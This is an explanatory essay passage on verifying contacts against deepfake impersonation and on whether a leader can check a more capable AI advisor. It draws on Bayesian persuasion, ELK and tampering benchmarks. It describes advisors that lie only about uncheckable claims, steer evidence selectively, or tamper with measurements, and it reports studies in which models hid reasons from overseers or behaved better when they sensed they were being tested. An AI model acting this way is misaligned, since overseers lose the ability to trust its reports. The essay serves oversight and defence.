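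The leader has to call back on a number she held before the suspicious contact began. In July 2026 the FBI warned about criminals who use AI-generated videos and copies of official websites to impersonate staff of its own complaints centre. Someone who searches for an official number may therefore find the impostor's. An impostor could also plant a number in advance. If someone posing as a private secretary gave the leader a false new number for the general in March, she would reach the impostor when she called back in June.

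Calling back also fails if the impostor controls the real contact's phone or account. The FBI reports that impostors ask targets for authentication codes, which let them copy the target's contact list to their own device. With other codes they can take over whole accounts. A call back through the same app might then reach the impostor, so a different route, such as the contact's office landline, is safer.

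For a head of government, the loss of privacy matters more than the few minutes. If her officials verify and connect all her calls for safety, they will know whom she consults and can delay the calls they dislike. The retired general would then no longer be an independent channel. She could avoid this by collecting a few phone numbers in person, keeping them on paper, and dialling them herself.

### Agreed questions and phrases

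According to TechRadar, a Ferrari executive received messages and then a call in 2024 from someone posing as the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The attempt failed when the executive asked which book Vigna had recently recommended to him and the caller could not answer.

Such a question needs no preparation, but it works only if the answer is private. An impostor who had stolen the two men's messages could have used AI to search them for the title during the call. The real Vigna might also have forgotten the book, so a wrong answer doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to call back.

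The FBI suggests that families agree on a secret word or phrase, and a leader can do the same with close contacts. She needs a different phrase for each contact, since one shared by 20 people will soon leak. She also has to make the caller give the phrase first. If she gives it to someone impersonating a general, he can use it to impersonate her to the real general. Anyone listening to the call also learns the phrase, so a list of single-use phrases is safer, though somebody has to keep the list up to date and secret.

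Even a fresh phrase can mislead the leader. An impostor could call both her and the general, imitating each one's voice to the other. When she asked for the phrase, the impostor would ask the general for it and repeat his answer. The impostor could then relay most of what each of them said and change one sentence. A correct phrase therefore proves that the general is taking part, but not that the words she hears are his. She could break the relay by hanging up and calling him directly.

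### Verified accounts

The false Rubio account looked official only because its user had typed an official-looking name. If an account is verified, someone other than its user has checked whose it is. A government could, for example, give its ministers a directory of confirmed accounts. Two Signal users can also compare a "safety number", which the app calculates from their encryption keys. The number normally changes if one of them sets up the app from scratch on a new phone, so an unexpected change is a warning.

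Most of these warnings are false alarms, caused by people replacing their phones, so users may learn to ignore them. A directory also leaves out the leader's private contacts, such as the friend who runs a shipping company, unless the government registers them and so finds out who they are. Verification fails if an impostor is using the genuine account. Someone who tricks the general into linking a second device to his Signal account can write as him without changing the safety number.

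Governments also need to verify each other's accounts. In a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Rubio whether the State Department had an official procedure for authenticating messages from senior foreign officials.

### Delay, second approvals and visits

Impostors often demand speed and secrecy. An Interpol campaign in October 2026 used the slogan "Wait. Validate. Don't take the bait", and Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026) lists pressure to act quickly among the warning signs. A leader could make it a rule to wait until the next day before making any payment or appointment requested in a call. This would slow down genuine business, and it would help only if someone used the time to check the request. The Singapore group, which took its victim through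 messages, documents and a meeting, might well have waited another day.

A second approver helps if they check independently. Suppose a good impersonation fools one official in three. If two officials each make their own inquiries, it will fool both about one time in nine. If the second official only asks the first whether the minister approved, the chance of fooling both stays close to one in three.

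The Singapore police offer a simpler rule that doesn't require anyone to work out who is calling. They tell the public that officials will never ask by email, telephone or video call for a money transfer or bank login details. A leader could tell her contacts that she will never ask them for money or a login code, or to keep anything from their own staff. She would have to keep to this even when it was inconvenient, because one genuine exception would make a later fake request believable. The rule would not have protected Cardin, since a former foreign minister could properly ask a senator about missiles.

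For the gravest decisions, such as a military strike, someone should confirm the request in person if there is time. ETV Bharat's *Scammers Using Deepfake Videos Of PM, CMs In Social Media Political Ads* (2026) reports that an Indian agency similarly advises citizens who doubt a supposed welfare scheme to visit the office concerned. A government can send its ambassador to the foreign ministry, which may take an hour or a day. But a visit confirms only who the messenger is. An officer who brings a request from an allied president may have received it from a cloned voice, so the leader should also ask how the officer received it.

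### When the urgent call is genuine

A leader who refuses every call she can't confirm will miss some real warnings. Suppose she receives 200 calls a year from apparent contacts on unfamiliar numbers, of which two are fake. She tries to call each contact back, but one genuine contact in ten can't be reached because they are travelling or have lost their phone. She will fail to confirm the two fakes and about 20 genuine calls, so an unconfirmed call is about 91% likely to be genuine. However, one fake might do more harm than refusing all the unconfirmed genuine calls.

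She can keep most of the benefit by listening to an unconfirmed caller without revealing anything or doing anything she can't undo. Kuleba's own advice was to verify the source and "not tell the truth to strangers". If the caller warns that missiles are heading for a port, she can order the dockers into shelters and ask the air force what its radar shows. If the alarm were false, the port would lose an hour's work. If the caller wants her to fire back, she should wait until the air force confirms the missiles on radar.

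The 91% would be too high in a crisis if impostors chose to call then, as the Singapore group did with its story about the Strait of Hormuz. Real contacts are also harder to reach during a crisis. Leaders can make checks less awkward by agreeing on them beforehand, so that a president who hears "I'll ring you back" does not take it as an insult.

### AI doubles that leaders authorise

Some leaders now use AI imitations of themselves to speak for them. At a congressional hearing in March 2025, Krishnamoorthi had an AI-generated double ask a question to demonstrate the danger of impersonation. He called it "Deepfake Raja", although it was not meant to deceive anyone. Two months later, the chief executives of the payments company Klarna and the video-call company Zoom used AI avatars to present company results.

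A double that reads out a text its owner has approved is passing on the owner's testimony, as a press secretary would, but one that answers questions may say things its owner has never considered. It could also pass most of the checks described above, since it could write from the verified account, know the secret phrase and pick up when somebody rings back. Those checks would show that the foreign minister had authorised the double, but not that he had agreed to what it promised. A leader who hears an important commitment this way should ask whether the minister himself has seen it, and get him to confirm it.

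Owners can reduce the confusion by having the double identify itself as a double, giving it a separate account and forbidding it to make requests or commitments. But people who often deal with authorised doubles will get used to their small faults. They may no longer be suspicious when a speaker's mouth is slightly out of sync with the words, which was one of the signs that the Singapore police found in the false meeting.

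## Whether a leader's own evidence still checks a better-informed AI advisor

Once a leader knows that she is talking to the real foreign minister, she still has to decide whether to act on what he says. She may ask an AI advisor that has read every report in her government and is better than she is at almost any kind of analysis. She can't follow all of its reasoning, but she can still go and look at things for herself. The argument that this protects her has five premises:

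1. She can observe some things without the advisor.
2. Those things bear on the decision.
3. The advisor does not choose which of them she observes.
4. She can interpret what she observes.
5. She has time to observe them before she has to act.

If all five hold, the advisor can't tell her much that is false without some risk that she will notice. But all five have to hold for the same decision, and if each held independently for four decisions in five, they would all hold for only about one in three.

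Suppose the advisor tells a minister that an old dam is safe until spring, so she doesn't need to drain the reservoir. She can stand on the dam, read the water level from a painted gauge and talk to the keeper, and the advisor can't stop her unless it controls her travel. Observing first-hand would be harder if the decision concerned a foreign government's intentions or the code in a payment system, because there is nowhere she could go to look at those.

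What a leader sees at a dam may not bear on her decision. Water can wash soil out from under a dam for a long time before anything shows on the surface. Pressure sensors buried in the dam would give her better evidence than a painted gauge, but she would need somebody to explain the readings. The evidence she can interpret most easily is often the least relevant. If she asks the advisor whether a damp patch is harmless, she is relying on the advisor again.

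She may also not have time to check, because a visit takes a day and a dam in serious trouble may fail sooner. Waiting won't always show whether the advice was good, either. If the advisor had told her to drain the reservoir and she had done so, she would never learn whether the dam would have held.

The advisor can also direct the leader's attention just by mentioning a crack on the east side, as a briefing can before a school visit. Economists have studied how much an informed party can gain by choosing what evidence someone else receives, even if it has to report that evidence honestly.

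### A prosecutor who reports honestly

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when she is at least 50% confident of guilt. Without evidence she would acquit everyone, and after a perfect investigation she would convict only the 30 who are guilty.

The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses which forensic tests to run and whom to question, but the law requires him to report the full result. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then convicts all 60 incriminated defendants, half of whom are guilty.

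She knows that he designed the investigation to get convictions and that half the people she convicts are innocent. But she can't tell which half, and she would be wrong just as often if she acquitted all 60. The investigation therefore produces twice as many convictions as perfect evidence would, but her verdicts are no more accurate than they would be with no evidence.

An AI advisor that decides which analyses to run and which records to search is in a similar position to the prosecutor. It could report every result to the minister honestly and still lead her to the decision it favours.

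### A check that the prosecutor can offset

Suppose the judge also has her own evidence, from a check that clears each innocent defendant with probability *q* and never clears a guilty one. If the prosecutor changed nothing, a check with *q* = 50% would save 15 of the 30 innocent people she would otherwise convict.

But he can change the investigation. Let *x* be the share of innocent defendants whom it incriminates. After the check, the incriminated defendants whom it has not cleared include all the guilty, who are 0.3 of all defendants, and 0.7*x*(1 − *q*) who are innocent. The judge will convict them as long as the innocent do not outnumber the guilty:

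0.7*x*(1 − *q*) ≤ 0.3

The prosecutor therefore raises *x* until the two sides are equal, at *x* = 3 / (7(1 − *q*)). This keeps wrongful convictions at 30% of all cases. He can keep raising *x* as the check improves until *q* = 4/7, about 57%, when *x* = 1 and he is incriminating every innocent defendant. If the check is better than that, he has no more innocent people to incriminate, and wrongful convictions fall to 0.7(1 − *q*).

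| Chance that the check clears an innocent defendant | Innocent people incriminated, per 100 defendants | Cleared by the check | Wrongly convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 57% (4/7) | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| 100% | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The check fails at first because, when it does not clear a defendant, it makes the judge a little more confident that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor takes advantage of this by giving her weaker evidence.

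Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, analyse a similar check, which exposes each false statement with a fixed probability. Their formula gives the same threshold of 4/7 for these numbers. But above it, their persuader sometimes describes a guilty defendant as innocent, because the judge will convict if the check exposes that lie.

They also show that the prosecutor can't offset a check that reports the truth whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Suppose the judge learns for certain whether the defendant is guilty in a random half of cases. In the other half she learns nothing new, so the prosecutor can do no better than his original investigation, and wrongful convictions fall from 30 to 15. This is a reason for the minister to have inspectors tell her which claims they confirmed and which they could not check, as well as which they found false.

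Vague statements weaken a check even more. In Min and Ederer's model, even perfect lie detection is useless if the persuader can make statements too vague to be false. The prosecutor could say "he may or may not be guilty" about all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, and admit that the other 40 are innocent. He would get his 60 convictions without lying. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection (2022)* studies a decision-maker who has to pay for each inspection. In her best outcome, she inspects precise claims at random and never inspects vague ones. A minister could ask her advisor to replace "the dam may need attention" with a statement an engineer could prove wrong.

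### What the calculation assumes

The prosecutor can design his investigation around the judge's check only if he knows that it exists and how good it is. If he designed it for a judge with no check, and she secretly had one that cleared half of innocent defendants, wrongful convictions would fall from 30 to 15. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly note that even a little extra information would help the judge once the prosecutor has incriminated a defendant, because she is then exactly undecided about whether to convict. A minister's own evidence is therefore most useful when her advisor doesn't expect it, which is hard to arrange if the advisor manages her diary and reads her mail.

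The calculation also assumes that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and that the prosecutor cannot change it afterwards and loses nothing when the check clears someone he incriminated. A human official might then be ashamed or lose their job.

Samad and Rentschler, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, tested the theory on 240 students. A sender saw a ball drawn from an urn with one red and two blue balls, and earned $2 if a receiver guessed that it was red. The receiver earned $2 for a correct guess. A check flagged false messages with a probability of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the group. Senders did not lie more as the probability rose, so the check helped the receivers. Min and Ederer's formula had predicted that senders would lie more to offset the check, making it useless at probabilities up to 50%.

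*Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) suggests one reason people hold back. Most participants who had to persuade somebody told the truth, even when the experiment paid them to lie, because they wrongly expected the truth to be more believable. An AI advisor might not make this mistake or dislike lying. If its developers trained it by rewarding whatever persuaded people, it might behave more like the prosecutor in the theory than like the students.

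### When the leader has information or can investigate

Other published models agree that a decision-maker's own information limits persuasion, but not that it always benefits her. *Experimental design to persuade* (Kolotilin, 2015) finds that the persuader does worse as public information becomes more precise. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) considers a persuader who first asks the receiver what she privately knows, then adapts the evidence to her answer. In the settings studied, this achieves no more than showing everyone the same evidence could. That is reassuring about an advisor that asks the minister questions, since she decides what to answer, but less so about one that can read her private notes.

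A leader who can investigate further does better than the judge with the weak check, at least in simple cases. Suppose the judge could learn the truth about any defendant by giving up one-fifth of the value of a correct verdict. She would then convict without investigating only if she were at least 80% confident. To keep her from investigating, the prosecutor's best response is to incriminate just seven or eight innocent people along with the 30 guilty, so she benefits from being able to investigate even though she never does.

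Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, show that this holds for a wider range of investigations. The threat of investigation always hurts the persuader, and it helps the receiver when there are two states of the world and two actions. With more options, it can leave her worse off. In one of their examples, the persuader thinks the receiver overreacts to news. The easier it is for her to investigate, the less the persuader tells her, to keep her from learning enough to make an extreme decision. An advisor that expected a minister to evacuate a whole valley at the first sign of trouble might give her a less informative report if she could easily send engineers to check.

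The prosecutor also cannot run extra tests in secret. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, let a persuader do this and reveal only the results it likes. They find that the persuader cannot do as well as the prosecutor if it would benefit from hiding some results and the receiver is unsure enough how many extra tests it can run. An AI advisor could run a thousand versions of an analysis overnight, so a minister should give little weight to one favourable result unless she can see a log of the others.

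### Spot checks that never reach the lies

A minister is more likely to check a sample of her AI advisor's claims than to work out the advisor's best strategy. Suppose the advisor makes 100 claims about the dam, and she can check 60 of them. It lies in five of the 40 she can't check, such as claims about the foundations. Whether she checks ten claims or all 60, she will find them all true.

This record would be no evidence of whether her advisor was honest or lied only where it was safe. If she thought the two were equally likely before the checks, she should still think so afterwards. In practice, she would probably come to trust the advisor more.

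If she drew ten of the 100 claims at random, and somebody could check whichever ones came up, she would have about a 42% chance of catching at least one lie. She would need to draw 45 for a 95% chance. Some checks would be expensive, because engineers might have to drill into the dam. As with the schools, she shouldn't let anyone swap a difficult claim for an easier one.

The advisor only needs a good guess about which claims the leader can check, and an AI system with information about her staff, budget and travel plans could often make one.

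### A diamond that may have gone

AI researchers face a version of the same problem when they train systems that know more than they do. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, where an AI protects a diamond. The AI considers many plans, predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each, and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would look just as good if the plan let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

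To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that someone would tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of information latent knowledge, and they want a way to train the AI to report it. They think adding more cameras is sensible but don't want to rely on it, since a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every camera.

Training the AI on questions that people can already answer with confidence may not make it answer harder ones honestly, because two different systems would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" reports what its own picture of the world implies. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. They give the same answers when people can tell what happened, but different ones when the video would mislead a person. If the people who grade the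 answers sometimes make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

An advisor that works like a human simulator would predict what the minister would conclude after walking along the top of the dam, and tell her that. Her visit would then confirm its answer whether or not the foundations were sound. She can test such an advisor only with evidence it did not expect her to have when it answered.

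Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that better grading does not remove this difficulty. They define an honest answer as the one the system itself considers most probable. If the graders make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training method that accepts any system that performs well enough may produce one that imitates the graders instead of an honest one. If the graders do make mistakes during training, and the system can learn the pattern, every fully capable system will imitate the graders.

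The theorem about perfect grading shows that the bad outcome is possible but does not estimate how likely it is. It covers methods that judge a system only by its behaviour, so researchers could still succeed by examining the system's internal workings. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes work on this approach, which tries to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras.

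### Several instruments, all wrong

Measurement tampering means interfering with several measurements at once so that they falsely show a good result. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets on which researchers can test ways to detect it.

One set turns the diamond story into short computer programs. A "robber" and a "protector" take turns changing what is in a vault. Three measurements then give the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its description includes the word "diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, and other code fakes the shine and the description, so all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

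Another set consists of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target. An auditor can check the bank's website, call the bank and analyse the transactions. In some stories, the AI misses the target and plans to forge the website and the records. A leader who asks for three separate confirmations could be in the auditor's position if one system can influence all three.

Roger and colleagues then tried to detect tampering using what a language model had learned while predicting the measurements. One method looked for cases in which the measurements disagreed, because a failed attempt at tampering may falsify only some of them. It did best on the profit stories but was still far from perfect. On a set about whether computer code worked, none of their methods came close to the accuracy they could reach with the true answers. The examples are artificial because the researchers created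 the discrepancies themselves instead of training an AI to tamper. Still, the method suggests that a minister should investigate when two instruments disagree, even if a third supports her advisor.

### Evidence that AI models misreport

Researchers have seen AI models mislead the people they work for, mostly in tests designed to give them an incentive to do so. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a share trader in a simulated company. It received an illegal insider tip, traded on it, and consistently hid the real reason for the trade from its manager, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

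Models can also give incomplete reasons without any such pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When the hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A minister who asks her AI advisor to explain its assessment that the dam is safe may therefore get an explanation that leaves out what determined the assessment.

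Training can reduce this behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information it should have reported. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to note in its reasoning that it was being tested, and it acted covertly less often when it did. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when there is no sign that anyone is checking, as with the advisor that lied only about the foundations.

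The three studies are good evidence that a model can misreport without instructions to do so, but weak evidence about how often the minister's own advisor would. None of them measured how often an advisor misleads a leader in ordinary use, and developers have since replaced all the models tested.

### What is expensive to fake

Some kinds of evidence are harder for a misleading advisor to fake than others. Suppose it says that a new canal supplies 1,000 villages when the water reaches only 600. It could easily generate pictures of full tanks in the other 400. But if somebody turns on a tap there, water will come out only if someone has supplied it. The physical scale protects the leader, because faking running water in 400 villages would take nearly as much work as supplying them.

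Villagers who don't know each other also make it harder for the advisor to mislead the leader, provided they haven't all taken their accounts from the same AI. The advisor would have to influence people in hundreds of places, any of whom might complain to a relative or a newspaper.

Both protections are much stronger if the advisor can't predict what the minister will check. If her staff telephone 20 villages drawn at random, there is less than one chance in 25,000 that all 20 have water. As with the field checks in Khandwa, this works only if the list stays secret. She should draw the villages after the advisor has made its claim, and use dice or slips of paper instead of a computer the advisor can read. This takes very little effort and is probably the best precaution if she can take only one.

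Later consequences are the hardest to fake, because crops will die in August if the water has not arrived. They usually come too late for the current decision, but they can help with the next one if the minister writes down what the advisor predicted. Even after a long record of success on small matters, an advisor could mislead her about the one it cares about. She also needs to learn the outcomes from somebody other than the advisor. In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) study people who receive an endless series of messages from a source that may be inventing them. In the cases they analyse, even perfectly rational people learn only part of the truth in the long run.

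### True facts that mislead

A sceptic could reply that it hardly matters how hard it is to fabricate evidence, because an advisor can mislead a leader using only true facts. The prosecutor did not fabricate anything either. The canal might in fact supply all 1,000 villages while emptying a lake that 300 other villages depend on. The minister could telephone any of the 1,000 villages, and each call would support the advisor's claim.

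Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, used AI to write positive and negative articles containing exaggerations, complete fabrications or facts selected from mainstream news reports. The fabrications changed readers' opinions substantially, but no more than the selected facts did.

This result supports the sceptic, though a minister has an advantage over those readers. She can ask her advisor who loses from the canal and what the strongest evidence against it is. If the advisor leaves out the lake when asked directly, it has done more than choose a favourable emphasis, and she has an answer she can later hold against it. But she can only ask about something more specific than "who loses" if she has thought of it, and an advisor that knows much more than she does will know of many things she hasn't thought of.

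### Rival AI advisors

A more hopeful reply is that a second AI can supply the questions for her. In the prosecutor example, suppose a defence lawyer can order any test on the 60 incriminated defendants and wants as many acquittals as possible. He would order the tests that clear the 30 innocent ones, and the judge would get every verdict right. She wouldn't need to understand forensic science, because each lawyer would have a reason to expose what the other left out.

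In an experiment reported in *Reducing Misinformation (2023)*, media firms spent significantly more on accuracy when readers got their news from several sources. Fact-checking improved the news available to readers but did not lead firms to make their own articles more accurate. When firms faced competition, it made them spend less on accuracy. A minister may therefore gain more from a real rival to her main advisor than from a program that only checks that advisor's statements.

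In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues also tested rival AI advisors. Two AI models argued for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The debaters could quote the story, and software showed the judges which quotations were genuine. This gave the judges some evidence that neither debater could fake, but a minister would have to arrange such a check herself. The questions also had known answers, unlike many political decisions.

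Adding rival advisors can leave a decision-maker worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that this can happen when disclosing evidence takes money or effort, because each informed party may disclose less if others might do it. The problem may be smaller for AI systems that can easily search a million documents, but it would still matter if getting the evidence required drilling into a dam.

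AI rivals may also not be very independent. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Suppose an advisor makes ten misleading claims and a rival would normally expose seven. If the two share the error behind half of the claims, the rival will expose only three or four. Two copies of one model, or two models from a company with an interest in the canal, would be worse still. The minister should get her advisors from different developers, give each its own access to the original records, and have each answer before seeing the other's answer.

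If two AI advisors disagree, a leader may be unable to follow the argument, but she can ask each what she would find if it were right. Suppose one says that a dam is sound and the other says that water is carrying soil out from underneath it. The first should expect the water seeping out at the bottom to be clear, and the second should expect it to be muddy. She can collect some in a glass jar and look. If both expect clear water, perhaps because the soil has only just begun to move, the sample will not show which is right, and she will have to ask for a test on which their predictions differ.
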